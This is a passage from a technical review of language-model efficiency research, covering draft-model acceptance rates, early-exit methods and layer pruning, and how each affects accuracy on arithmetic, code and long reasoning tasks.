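The count of cliff tokens is probably too high, however. Qwen3-8B gave 48% of its cliff tokens a probability of more than 99%. Such a token can lower the chance of success by at most about one percentage point, because the chance before it is an average over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and this token has over 99% of the weight. Most of these cases are presumably noise, which is hard to avoid when a test with 64 samples runs at every position of a long text. The comparison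 of 60% with 23% is more reliable, since it used new samples and only 22% of the cliff tokens for the model in that comparison were near-certain.

Two models of the same size can also agree on almost every token and still differ greatly in ability. The Qwen Pilot Team (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. On competition problems, the two versions gave nearly identical probabilities at more than 83% of positions under one training method and more than 98% under another. Letting the trained version choose a small fraction of the tokens in the untrained version's text recovered the accuracy gained in training, and the reverse swap, with a similarly small number of tokens, erased it. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the same recovery for several pairs of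 models. In *Finding the Cracks* (2026), replacing tokens identified as critical raised accuracy much more than replacing random ones.

An average acceptance rate weights every token equally, so it can be very high even if the few rejected tokens account for most of what makes the larger or better-trained model useful.

### Letting the small model write most of the text

A direct test would be to keep the small model's tokens without checking them and see whether the answers are still correct. Fu and colleagues nearly did this by training a router, a network of 56 million parameters, to predict whether each token the small model proposes would change the meaning. If so, the large model chooses that token instead. On AIME, the large model wrote about 12% of the tokens and the pair solved 55% of the problems, almost as many as the large model alone. When they trained the router to catch every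 difference, including harmless ones, the large model wrote 14% of the tokens but accuracy was only 40%.

Compared with an acceptance rate, this is much better evidence that the large model need not choose most of the tokens, but it doesn't show that the large model can ignore them. Each time the large model takes over, it first has to process the tokens the small model has written since the large model last ran, to bring its stored keys and values up to date. The reported average of 5.5 billion active parameters per token leaves out this processing, because it adds only 12.4% of the large model's 32 billion to the small model's 1.5 billion. When this processing is counted, the large model still does nearly all the arithmetic it would do if it wrote the whole text itself, and it uses the results when it chooses the decisive tokens.

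High acceptance is therefore evidence only that many tokens are predictable from a context that the large model helped to write. Attached drafters also rely on states that the large model computed while processing that context. For a predictable token, a full pass may add little to the choice of that token but still matter for later ones.

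## How early in the network is the next token settled?

Attached drafters such as DFlash predict a token from states that the target model computed at earlier tokens. If those states contain so much information about the token, the target model may reach its own final prediction well before the last layer. Early exit would then stop there and skip the remaining layers. Estimates of the possible saving range from four fifths of the layers in a small model from 2022 to less than 1% in several newer models. Much of this difference comes from how researchers read predictions from the intermediate layers.

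### The exit rule

*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) presents CALM, an algorithm that later work builds on. CALM processes each new token as follows.

1. Run the next layer and apply an output matrix to the result, as the logit lens does, to get a provisional prediction.
2. Compute a confidence score c for that prediction, between 0 and 1.
3. If c is at least a threshold λ, output the most probable token and skip the remaining layers. Otherwise return to step 1.
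4. At the last layer, output the most probable token whatever the score.

"Confident Adaptive Language Modeling" compares three confidence scores for deciding when to exit early. One is the gap between the layer's two highest token probabilities. Another is the cosine similarity of the state before and after the layer, which is 1 if the layer leaves the state's direction unchanged. The third is the output of a small classifier trained to predict whether the layer's top token matches the final one. The probability gap generally allowed the earliest exits, but it needs a multiplication by the output matrix at every layer. At one strict setting on news summaries, the model ran an average of 5.73 of its 8 decoder layers per token but did more than twice the usual decoder arithmetic. It was still 1.41 times as fast as the full model, because the chip can start the next layer while it computes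 the score.

To choose the threshold λ, they ran sample prompts at a high value and lowered it in steps. They stopped when they could no longer be 95% confident that the output stayed, on average, within a chosen distance of the full model's.

Checking at every layer would be wasteful in current small models too. Kaplan (2026) calculates in *One Size Does Not Fit All* that one multiplication by the output matrix takes as much computation as 5 layers in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.4 layers in a 7-billion-parameter model. Kaplan therefore uses a single exit per model.

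### Missing keys and values

A token that exits early leaves no keys and values in the layers it skips, where later tokens may need them. Shen and Zou (2026), in *River-LLM*, sort the existing remedies into four kinds:

- Recomputing: save the token's state at the exit, and run the skipped layers later if another token needs them. In a long text this saves hardly any computation.
- Falling depth: let no token run deeper than the one before it, so that the entries it needs always exist. Tokens late in the text then get few layers, however hard they are.
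- Copying the state: feed the state from the exit to every skipped layer, and compute approximate keys and values from that.
- Masking: hide the token from the layers it skipped. In Shen and Zou's tests this did so much damage that other tokens had to run through more layers to compensate.

When a token exits early, CALM copies its last computed state to the layers it skipped. To measure how this affects the output, Schuster and colleagues used an oracle that exits at the first layer whose top token matches the final layer's, so only the copied states could make the text differ from the full model's. The resulting summaries used an average of 1.53 of 8 layers per token and scored 38.24 on a measure of overlap with reference summaries, compared with 38.32 for the full model. The score fell to 23.02 when the researchers copied the keys and values themselves instead of computing new ones from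 the copied state.

The most optimistic estimate rests on the figure of 1.53 layers, which comes from a favourable case. The model was a T5 with two stacks of layers, one of which processed the whole article before the other began to generate text. The exits saved layers only in the generating stack. The researchers had also trained every layer of that stack to predict the next token, which ordinary training does not do. When the probability gap, a real confidence score, replaced the oracle, summaries needed from 1.73 layers (a speedup of 3.53 times) to 5.73 layers (1.41 times), depending on how much the text could change.

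Shen and Zou ran a similar oracle on Llama 3.2 1B, a more typical model with a single stack of 16 layers, after attaching trained exit layers. On school mathematics, it gave a theoretical speedup of 3.3 times, or about 5 layers per token, with a 6% drop in accuracy. This speedup assumes that choosing the exit and replacing the missing keys and values take no time. They found that none of the four remedies achieved much of it in practice.

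Their own remedy sends a token that exits through copies of the remaining layers with 4-bit weights, which supply the missing keys and values. On school mathematics, tokens left the full-precision layers after an average of 3.79 of 16, and the next token still matched the full model's 98% of the time. This shows that the later layers tolerate low precision, but not that tokens settle by layer 4, because each token still passes through some version of every layer.

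### How errors build up

A wrong token from an early exit affects everything after it, as a wrong draft token would if it went unchecked. Schuster and colleagues replaced single tokens in otherwise normal summaries and found that replacements nearer the start did more harm. They therefore set a higher threshold for exiting at the start of a text and lowered it as the text went on.

Kaplan measured how quickly the text falls apart without any full passes. The test used a 24-layer Qwen2.5 model with a trained readout at layer 12, a matrix that works like a tuned lens. When every token came from layer 12, the text stayed coherent for a median of about eight tokens. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly the full model predicts the text, was 178, compared with 1.70 for the model's normal output. (A perplexity of 1 would mean perfect prediction.)

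One possible explanation is that Kaplan had fitted the readout only to good text, so it failed once the text began to drift. Refitting it on the garbled text cut the perplexity to 16, but the coherent stretch grew only to nine tokens. Occasional full passes through the network helped more when low confidence triggered them. With half the full compute, full passes at fixed intervals gave a perplexity of 14.4, while full passes only when confidence was low gave 3.2.

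### What intermediate layers predict

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used a tuned lens to read next-token predictions from the layers of four open models. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most frequent tokens, such as determiners and prepositions, more than 75% of the time. By the last layer, that share had fallen to about a third, and the model had dropped roughly 80% of those first guesses. Guessing a common token is the best available strategy when the model has little information about the context.

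Gupta and colleagues found that when the next word was a determiner, it first reached the top rank at around layer 5 of 32 on average, compared with about layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. An early guess can be right without being settled, because a layer that nearly always predicts "the" will be right whenever "the" comes next, and an exit rule cannot identify those cases in advance. The order was the same when the researchers recorded the last time the token rose to the top instead of the first, so luck does not fully explain the difference.

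The pattern was clearer for facts that take several tokens to write, such as "New York City" after "The Statue of Liberty is located in". For three-token answers, the first token became the top prediction at around layer 27 of Pythia-6.9B, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. Choosing which answer to begin takes most of the layers and completing it takes fewer, a difference that a single average exit depth hides.

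On multiple-choice questions, the permitted answers ranked highest by about the middle of the network, and the models chose among them in later layers. Gupta and colleagues checked this without the lens. While a model was answering a question with options A to D, they overwrote its state at one layer with the state from a different task, where the answer was "positive" or "negative". The model still answered with a letter if they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" if they did it past that point. An exit halfway up could therefore produce a valid letter before the model had determined which one was right.

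### Training a model to predict early

*LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava et al., 2024) tracked the predictions of Llama 1 7B across layers on one programming prompt. Tokens needed an average of 23.45 of the 32 layers, so even a perfect exit rule with no overhead would have saved only about a quarter of the computation. Some easy tokens came late, such as the "for" at the start of a loop, which needed all 32 layers. Others came early but were later displaced. The token "range" was the top prediction from layer 7, lost its place between layers 22 and 26, and then returned. An oracle that stops at the first match would count "range" as settled at layer 7, so such oracles overstate how early predictions stabilise.

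The Meta team then changed the training so that it rewarded early predictions. They skipped layers at random, later ones more often, and added a penalty for wrong predictions at intermediate layers. All layers shared one output matrix. If x(l) is the state after layer l and g is the output step, the new loss is a weighted sum over layers,

J = Σ e(l) · CE(g(x(l)), y)

where y is the correct next token, CE is the usual prediction loss and the weights e(l) grow with depth. The table shows accuracy on the general knowledge test MMLU, in percent, before and after this further training.

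| Model | Last layer, before | Last layer, after | Middle layer, before | Middle layer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 46.0 | 43.1 | 38.9 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 55.2 | 53.7 | 49.2 | 52.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.5 | 60.5 | 27.6 | 38.1 |

The middle layer of Llama 2 13B did surprisingly well on MMLU even before the new training, but each MMLU answer is just one of four letters. On questions with free-text answers, the middle layer of Llama 2 7B scored 0.06%, compared with 25.1% at the last layer, and the new training raised the middle layer's score only to 4.1%. In Llama 3, the middle layer's predictions improved, but the last layer's score fell by 6 points. If the upper layers had been contributing nothing, shifting the prediction to an earlier layer should have lowered the score by less than that, although tuning the training might reduce the loss.

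Elhoushi and colleagues then used the early predictions as drafts. The first 8 layers of Llama 2 7B drafted up to 12 tokens at a time, and the other 24 layers checked them, reusing the states that the first 8 had computed. On news summaries, the full model accepted 68.9% of the drafted tokens, and generation was 1.86 times as fast. Checking kept quality nearly unchanged, but it required every token to pass through all 32 layers. Without checking, the first 8 layers wrote much worse summaries, and the score for overlap with reference summaries fell from 0.079 to 0.012, even though the full model had accepted more than two thirds of their drafted tokens. *LayerSkip* reports speedups of 1.34 to 2.16 times across models and tasks, and *SpecBound* (2026) also combines early drafts with full-depth checks.

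### Do newer models leave less room?

Most of these experiments used models that are now old. Wei and colleagues compared 19 models, including some from 2025, without training any of them to exit. They built a score that rewards an exit for skipping many layers and for resembling the final output. For an exit at layer l of L,

A(l) = S(l)^α · ((L − l)/L)^(1−α)

where S(l) is the cosine similarity between the outputs at layer l and at the last layer, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and α sets the balance between the two aims. A model's score is the average of A(l) over all layers but the last. It is easy to misread as a share of layers that could go. With α = ½ and 32 layers, a model whose every layer matched the final output exactly would score about 0.67. If the rescaling sends a cosine of 0 to ½, a model whose intermediate outputs bore no relation to the final one would still score 0.47.

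Their oracle experiments are easier to interpret. They ran every layer for each token, so no keys or values were missing, and then took the token from the first layer whose scores for the whole vocabulary were similar enough to the final scores to reach a threshold. For each model and test, they picked the threshold that would have skipped the most layers while accuracy fell by no more than 5 percentage points. Each test used 100 prompts.

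| Model | MMLU accuracy, full → exit | MMLU, layers skipped | GSM8K accuracy, full → exit | GSM8K, layers skipped | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41 → 38% | 4.69% | 21 → 17% | 2.13% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 8B | 54 → 52% | 0.18% | 37 → 33% | 0.04% | 0.46 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76 → 73% | 0.32% | 85 → 82% | 0.18% | 0.47 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24 → 24% | 0.00% | 53 → 53% | 0.00% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41 → 39% | 0.10% | 54 → 51% | 0.62% | 0.51 |
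| GPT-OSS-20B | 74 → 69% | 7.26% | 61 → 57% | 4.48% | 0.59 |

For Llama 3 8B, 0.18% means skipping one layer about every 17 tokens. Even the best result, for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, would save barely enough computation to offset the exit test.

Wei and colleagues conclude that newer generations leave less room for early exit and that mixtures of experts leave less room than dense models, but neither trend is secure. The step from Llama 2 to Llama 3 fits the first trend, but the Qwen family gained room for early exit, with scores rising from 0.36 for Qwen2 to 0.41 for Qwen2.5 and 0.51 for Qwen3. Their direct comparison of mixtures of experts with dense models has only one model of each kind, and GPT-OSS-20B, which has the highest score of all, is a mixture of experts.

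The evidence on training is more consistent. In early snapshots of Pythia-12B, similarity to the final output rose steadily with depth, but by the end of training it had settled at a low level in the middle layers. Elhoushi and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, where the last layer's predictions improved during training while the middle layer's got much worse. In a comparison of two versions of Qwen3-4B, training to follow instructions also pushed the match with the final output to later layers.

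Within the Qwen3 and Llama families, by contrast, larger models mostly scored higher, and Wei and colleagues see the most promise for early exiting in dense models with more than 20 billion parameters. Frontier models are very large but have also had long training and heavy post-training, so these trends alone aren't enough to predict how much room they leave for it.

The oracle is less of an upper limit than *The Diminishing Returns* suggests. It requires the scores for the whole vocabulary to agree with the final layer's, but the model in these tests always wrote its top token. An oracle that compared only the top token, like the one for CALM, would therefore lose no accuracy. *Layer-Level Control of Language Model Execution in Agent Frameworks* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counted how often a layer's top token matched the final one in Qwen3-8B, on 5,000 prompts that asked for a decision.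 Matches were sparse before layer 23 of 36 and became more common in deeper layers. Even by this looser test, few of these decisions could have skipped much more than a third of the layers.

The sample is also only 100 prompts, so the permitted loss of 5 points is just five answers. Qwen2-7B scores 24% on MMLU, which is no better than guessing among four options, so its result there means little.

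### Reading the same layers with trained exits

The biggest limitation, which Wei and colleagues acknowledge, is that they trained no exit heads. They applied the output matrix directly to every layer, so low similarity could mean either that the next token wasn't yet settled at that layer or that this method failed to detect it.

Direct readings of the middle layers miss much of what a trained readout can recover. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, Kaplan found that direct readings halfway through the network gave an acceptable token at most 1.4% of the time, compared with 61 to 78% for the trained readout. A token counted as acceptable if it belonged to the smallest set of top candidates holding 90% of the full model's probability. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) used a stricter test on Mistral 7B, counting only exact matches with the full model's top token.

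| Exit after block | Matches, untrained head | Matches, trained head |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5.5% | 30.2% |
| 23 | 19.6% | 40.4% |
| 27 | 33.7% | 49.4% |

These heads had little training data. With much more data, agreement with the network's final choice rose to between 35 and 53% across three models. But even about four blocks from the end of a 32-block network, the original heads matched the final choice only half the time. They also gave high probability to wrong tokens. Requiring 95% confidence before exiting saved 6.4% of the computation and raised perplexity from 11.3 to 15.6.

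Training the readout changes the results most for the Llama 3 family. When Elhoushi and colleagues read the middle layer of Llama 3 8B directly, its predictions looked like noise, with a perplexity of 110,000 on Wikipedia text. Kaplan's trained readout on the closely related Llama 3.1 8B gave an acceptable token 69% of the time at the same depth, and 62% of the time at layer 10 of 32. A good part of the apparent decline from Llama 2 to Llama 3 may therefore be a change in how the middle layers store information, but we can't tell how much because Kaplan did not test Llama 2.

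Kaplan also found large differences between kinds of text, whereas Wei and colleagues had found that the task made little difference. Kaplan had a 28-layer Qwen2.5 model exit at layer 14 and set the threshold for each kind of text so that 90% of the tokens produced there were acceptable. The model could then write 96% of the tokens in arithmetic word problems from layer 14, 57% in customer-service replies, 22% in English explanations and 8% in Chinese ones.

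The figure of 96% halfway through the network may overstate how much computation is spare. Kaplan then had three models solve 60 new arithmetic problems. The table gives the number of correct answers, with the share of tokens from the middle layer in brackets.

| Model | Full network | Exit if confidence exceeds 0.7 | Exit if confidence exceeds 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60 | 10 (55%) | 11 (46%) |
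| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 12 (69%) | 34 (57%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60 | 28 (78%) | 40 (74%) |

One problem asked for the mileage of a car that travels 75 miles on 5 gallons. With early exits, the model wrote that it needed to divide, then wrote "Miles: 1000", a number that appears nowhere in the question. As with acceptance rates, such errors barely change the average, because perhaps five of the 200 tokens in a solution contain the answer. Kaplan's measure of acceptability is also loosest just before a number, where many digits are plausible.

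Wrong early tokens may not be the only cause. Kaplan filled in the missing keys and values by copying states, as CALM does, so even the tokens that ran through the whole network attended to approximations in its upper half. The test doesn't separate the two causes. Either way, the answers depended on what the upper layers computed at tokens where the prediction had seemed settled.

When Kaplan replaced the matrix with a more elaborate readout, a small neural network, the rate of acceptable tokens rose only from 63.8% to 64.5%. Kaplan concludes that the missing information is not yet present at that depth.

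Guan and colleagues trained a bridge that carries the state of Qwen3-8B into the upper part of Qwen3-0.6B, a model whose layers are a quarter as wide, so that the small model could finish the computation. They tested it on 231 questions that each asked for one label from a fixed list. The full model got 70.6% right and the small one alone 48.1%. Exiting at layer 23 of 36 with the original output matrix gave 36.8%, but switching to the small model at the same layer gave 64.5%. When a trained controller chose the layer for each question, the large model stopped after an average of 25.8 layers and accuracy was 71.9%, about the same as the full model's. The controller sent 219 questions to the small model and exited directly on the other 12.

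That makes the case for spare computation in the upper third of a recent model stronger than Wei and colleagues' figures suggest, at least for one-word decisions. By layer 23, Qwen3-8B had done most of the computation that distinguished it from the small model, but it needed 13 more narrow layers before the output matrix could decode the answer.

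## How many layers can be removed, and what is lost?

An early exit reads a prediction from a layer that ordinary training never prepared to produce one. Deleting layers from the middle of the network avoids this problem because the last layers still turn the residual stream into a prediction. In 2024, two research groups found that open models could lose between a fifth and a half of their layers with little effect on some multiple-choice tests. In later experiments, such deletions did much more damage when the models had to calculate, write code or reason at length.

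### Why a network survives the loss of a layer

If x(0) is the vector at the start of the residual stream and f(l) is what layer l adds to it, the vector after L layers is

x(L) = x(0) + f(0) + f(1) + … + f(L−1)

*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that the final residual stream is the sum of the token embedding and a term from each layer. Each layer computes its term from the stream it receives, so removing one of 80 layers can matter more than it would if the terms were independent. Without layer 40, layer 41 gets an input unlike those in training, so its term changes, which alters the input to layer 42, and so on. The error stays small only if layer 40 was adding little. Removing a layer near the top should also do less harm than removing one near the bottom, because the error affects fewer later layers.

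Upper layers tend to change the residual stream less. *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason that applies to most current models, in which each sublayer rescales its input before using it. In a newly initialised network of this kind, the length of the stream vector grows roughly with the square root of depth, while each layer's addition stays about the same size. The vector is about eight times as long at layer 64 as at layer 1, so an addition of the same size changes its direction much less. Men and colleagues found the same tendency in trained models.

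### How to choose the layers

Men and colleagues score each layer by how much it turns the stream. They call the score block influence:

BI(l) = 1 − average of cos(x(l), x(l+1))

Here x(l) is the vector that enters layer l, x(l+1) is the vector that leaves it, and the average is over every token in a sample of text. A layer that doesn't change the vector's direction scores 0. To shorten a model, the researchers run it on a collection of books, rank the layers by block influence and delete those with the lowest scores.

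To delete n layers, Gromov and colleagues measure the angle between the residual stream entering each block of n consecutive layers and the stream leaving it, then remove the block with the smallest angle. They then "heal" the model by training a small correction to its weights on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text.

They also tried a simpler rule, deleting layers backwards from the second-to-last. On Llama 2 70B, the rule did badly without healing but almost as well as the angle rule with it. They take this as strong evidence that healing repairs the join between the remaining layers rather than teaching the model anything new.

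This rule keeps the last layer. Men and colleagues found that deleting that layer from Llama 2 7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Deleting only its attention sublayer raised perplexity to 7.65, while deleting only its feed-forward sublayer raised it to 12.35. They suggest that this feed-forward sublayer is in effect part of the output step.

### The results that made the case

Gromov and colleagues tested seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. As they removed more layers, accuracy on MMLU stayed nearly constant and then dropped suddenly to the level of guessing.

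| Models | Share of layers removed when MMLU accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 45–55% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen | 20% |

Men and colleagues removed about a quarter of the parameters from each of four models, without retraining. Across 13 tests, Llama 2 13B kept an average of 92% of its original score and Llama 2 7B kept 86%.

Both papers also report tasks on which removing layers hurt performance. On XSum, which asks for one-sentence summaries of news articles, Llama 2 7B's score fell from 19.40 to 0.67, while Llama 2 13B's fell only from 23.45 to 17.59. Gromov and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B got worse at the school mathematics in GSM8K as soon as they removed any layers. The same happened on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a short text.

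Average next-token prediction also got worse with every deletion, but after healing the decline was slow and smooth, even where MMLU accuracy collapsed. A model can therefore lose the ability to answer questions while its average prediction hardly changes. This fits the evidence from draft models that a few tokens can decide an answer.

### What retraining recovers

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, asked how much performance a shortened model can regain with modest resources. They removed a quarter of the layers from each of four models, choosing them by block influence, then trained each shortened model on the full model's answers to about 90,000 prompts. The table shows how much of the full model's score remained, averaged over seven multiple-choice tests and over four tests that require writing a solution, a program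 or a summary.

| Model | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.3% | 63.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 85.9% | 45.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 82.1% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.5% | 46.8% |

Part of the gap in the table comes from the scoring, because guessing earns 25% or 50% on these multiple-choice tests and next to nothing on a maths problem. If we subtract the guessing score from each result, the share of its multiple-choice ability that Llama kept falls from 90% to about 76%. If we also leave out OpenBookQA, a test on which even the full model does little better than guessing, the figure is about 86%.

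Shrestha and colleagues then tried conditions that should have favoured recovery. They retrained all the weights of three shortened models on about 54,000 solutions to GSM8K problems, again written by the full models, and tested them on other GSM8K problems. Llama's accuracy rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before layers were removed. Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%. Mistral's reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%.

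Different training raised these scores further. After training on the general prompts, the shortened Llama scored 60.1% on GSM8K, higher than after retraining on GSM8K itself. Mistral reached 28.5% when reinforcement learning followed the general training. The choice of training evidently matters a great deal, although none of these methods restored the original scores.

### Sums and brackets

A wrong answer on GSM8K can come from garbled text, a bad plan or an arithmetic error. To test arithmetic alone, Shrestha and colleagues took 200 problems with one-digit answers, such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", from a public arithmetic dataset. They checked whether the model gave the correct digit the highest probability. This takes a single forward pass, so no earlier mistake can affect the result.

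Deleting a single layer near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy substantially. With a quarter of the layers removed, accuracy averaged 29% across three models. Retraining recovered part of the lost accuracy. Llama came closest to full recovery, reaching about 50% compared with its original 60%.

When shortened models made arithmetic errors in longer solutions, the plan was often still correct. One model was asked how many eggs 32 chickens lay in a day if each lays six. It multiplied the right numbers but wrote 364 instead of 192.

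Code failed in a similar way. Deleting layer 23 of Qwen2.5 7B caused a sharp rise in mismatched brackets. One otherwise sensible program contained `arr[n - 1 - i)`, which opens with a square bracket and closes with a round one. Like the digits of a product, a closing bracket has low entropy in a good model but still takes computation, because the model has to track which brackets are open.

Much more retraining does not necessarily help. Nvidia made the public model Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth by removing half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and training the rest on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. Shrestha and colleagues trained this model somewhat further and measured 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the original model's score. The original got 58% of one-digit sums right. Accuracy after the removal was 13%, hardly better than picking one of ten digits at random, and training did not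 restore it.

However, Minitron lost twice as large a share of its layers as the other models did, and its developers report stronger results after further training on mathematics, code and instructions. Shrestha and colleagues therefore treat the Minitron result as only suggestive.

### Longer reasoning

Many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and their accuracy rises as they write more. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) examined whether accuracy still rises with longer reasoning after a few layers are removed. They tested two reasoning models, s1.1-7B and Qwen3-8B, with limits of 512 to 8,192 reasoning tokens. They removed the layers with the lowest block influence, deleted layers backwards from the end, or merged the weights of similar layers.

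Qwen3-8B still gained from longer reasoning after losing one of its 36 layers. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, its accuracy rose from 35% with the shortest reasoning allowance to 45% with the longest, averaged over the three methods. Without two layers, it rose only from 8% to 15%. Losing layers hurt the smaller model more. Removing one layer weakened the gain, and after two were removed, accuracy stayed flat or fell as the reasoning got longer. Qwen3-8B's MMLU score declined only gradually as layers were removed, but its AIME24 score was close to zero by the time a tenth of its layers had been removed using block influence.

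The shortened models often got stuck repeating themselves. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as looping if it contained at least ten copies of the same long phrase. When they removed one layer from Qwen3-8B, chosen by block influence, the share of looping answers rose from 10% to 40%. When they removed two, it rose to 100%. Merging layers instead caused almost no extra looping.

Some of this might be a failure to stop rather than to reason. In one example, a shortened s1.1-7B found the right candidate answer and then kept returning to cases it had already ruled out. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) describes the same behaviour in reasoning models with individual weights removed instead of layers, including models that continue after reaching the correct answer.

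But looping explains only part of the loss. When Wang and colleagues retrained all the weights of their shortened models on worked solutions, looping almost disappeared, yet accuracy stayed well below the full model's. Even after training on 10,000 solutions, the gap widened as the models reasoned for longer.

### Why multiple-choice tests hide the damage

Evaluators usually score multiple-choice tests by likelihood. They compare the probabilities that the model gives to each permitted answer and count the highest as the model's choice, so the model doesn't have to write anything.

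Suppose the right answer is B. An intact model gives B a probability of 90% and each of the other three letters 3%. A damaged model gives B 4%, each of the other letters 2%, and the remaining 90% to words that aren't answer options. Likelihood scoring counts both models as correct, although the damaged one would rarely write B if it had to generate the answer.

Men and colleagues removed nine of the 32 layers from a compressed version of Llama 2 7B. Its perplexity on books rose from 8.0 to 40.8, but its MMLU accuracy barely changed, from 43.2% to 43.4%.

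Errors also accumulate over longer answers. Suppose removing layers raises the chance of a fatal mistake from 0.1% to 1% per token, and mistakes are independent. The success rate then falls only from 99.9% to 99% for a one-token answer, but from 82% to 13% for a 200-token solution.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, compared the two kinds of scoring on the same MMLU questions by removing one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. When they scored by likelihood, only the first few layers seemed to matter. When the models had to write their answers, removing middle or later layers also caused large drops in the score.

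Gromov and colleagues found that removing layers from Llama 2 70B did not lower its MMLU score when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. But writing out the reasoning had already lowered the intact model's accuracy from about 69% to 43%. The model was probably getting little use from the reasoning, so the result is weak evidence that reasoning survives layer removal.

### Do layers specialise?

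Song and colleagues conclude from such experiments that retrieval and knowledge depend mainly on early layers, and reasoning on middle and later ones. When Llama 3.1 8B had to find the value that belongs to a given key in a list, removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points. Removing any later layer made almost no difference. HellaSwag, which they use as a test of common-sense knowledge, showed a similar pattern, with losses of up to 30 points. On GSM8K, by contrast, removing layer 6, 23 or 35 of Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy, sometimes by 50 points or more.

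This division is not secure, because the retrieval and knowledge tests were scored by likelihood, while the model had to write out its GSM8K solutions. The paper's own MMLU comparison shows that this difference alone can change how important later layers seem. When a set of mathematics problems was scored by likelihood, removing any single layer lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by no more than about 6 points. The layers that matter for GSM8K don't fit the division neatly either. Layer 6 is early, and layer 35 is the last in the network (counting from zero), so it may matter because it prepares the output rather than because it contributes to reasoning.

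A layer's importance does vary with the task. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) measured how accuracy changed when they removed single layers. Removing layer 14 of the open model OLMo reduced its accuracy by about 41% on a set of mathematics problems and 1% on a set of programming tasks. Removing layer 23 of Mistral improved its accuracy in mathematics by about 25% and reduced it in programming by about 6%.

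### Redundant on average, essential for a few tokens

Block influence is an average over tokens, so it can understate the importance of a layer that matters for only a few of them. For example, layer A might turn the stream by 60 degrees for one token in a hundred and hardly turn it for the rest, with a cosine of 0.99. Its block influence would be about 0.015. Layer B, which turns the stream slightly for every token, with a cosine of 0.98, would score 0.020. The rule would delete layer A before layer B, even if the model computes a sum at that one token in a hundred.

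The ranking of layers by influence can depend on the sample text. When Wang and colleagues scored Qwen3-8B on books, the three layers with the least influence were 20, 17 and 21. On mathematics problems, they were 2, 3 and 1. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ranking was nearly the same on both.

In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) overwrote one layer of GPT-2 Medium with a copy of another and found a related difference between typical and unusual text. Garcia measured the change in next-token probabilities with KL divergence, which is zero if they stay the same. For layers 4 and 6, it averaged 0.042 over 100 prompts but reached 1.00 on the worst one. Garcia attributes such extremes to unusual tokens in the prompts. Overwriting a layer isn't the same as deleting it, but in both cases a low average can hide large changes on some prompts.

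A layer can also be essential while changing the stream very little for any token. Hinostroza and colleagues prove that, for any set of examples, there is a network that gets every example right but gets every one wrong if its lowest-scoring layer is removed. In that network, the layer makes a tiny change that later layers amplify. Something similar happens in real models such as OLMo, where layer 16 has a low score, yet removing it reduced accuracy by an average of 66% over ten sets of tasks. Across three models, the correlation between a layer's score and the accuracy lost without it ranged from moderate (0.46) to very weak (0.15).

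### Milder removal and better choices

Shrestha and colleagues found, however, that Llama and Qwen kept roughly 85 to 90% of their performance after losing two layers, and generated text 1.10 to 1.15 times as fast. Removing a quarter of the layers made them about 1.3 times as fast but reduced their accuracy much more.

Choosing the layers better also helps. Ding, Tong and colleagues showed that the effect of deleting a layer depends on which other layers remain (*Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, 2026). They measured the damage from many random combinations of deletions, trained a small network to predict the damage from other combinations, and removed the layers that contributed least on average. With nine of its 32 layers removed this way, Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 45 on Wikipedia text, compared with about 2,550 when using block influence to choose the layers.

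Removing the same number of layers by block influence raised the older Llama 2 7B's perplexity to only 82. The two models divide text into tokens differently, so their perplexities aren't strictly comparable, but that can't explain a gap this large. Llama 3 seems to tolerate this kind of removal less well.

When Hinostroza and colleagues chose which layers to remove by measuring accuracy on HellaSwag's training questions, Llama 3 8B still scored above 75% on the test with 22% of its layers removed. This weakens the earlier finding that removing any layers lowers HellaSwag accuracy, although the layers removed for one test may be needed for another.

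The results on long reasoning also depend on which layers are removed. After light retraining, Qwen3-8B solved 17 of the 30 AIME24 problems with two of its last layers removed, but only 6 with two middle layers removed. Wang and colleagues chose the training settings using results on the same 30 problems, which inflates both scores. Even so, removing some pairs of layers clearly does much less damage than removing others.

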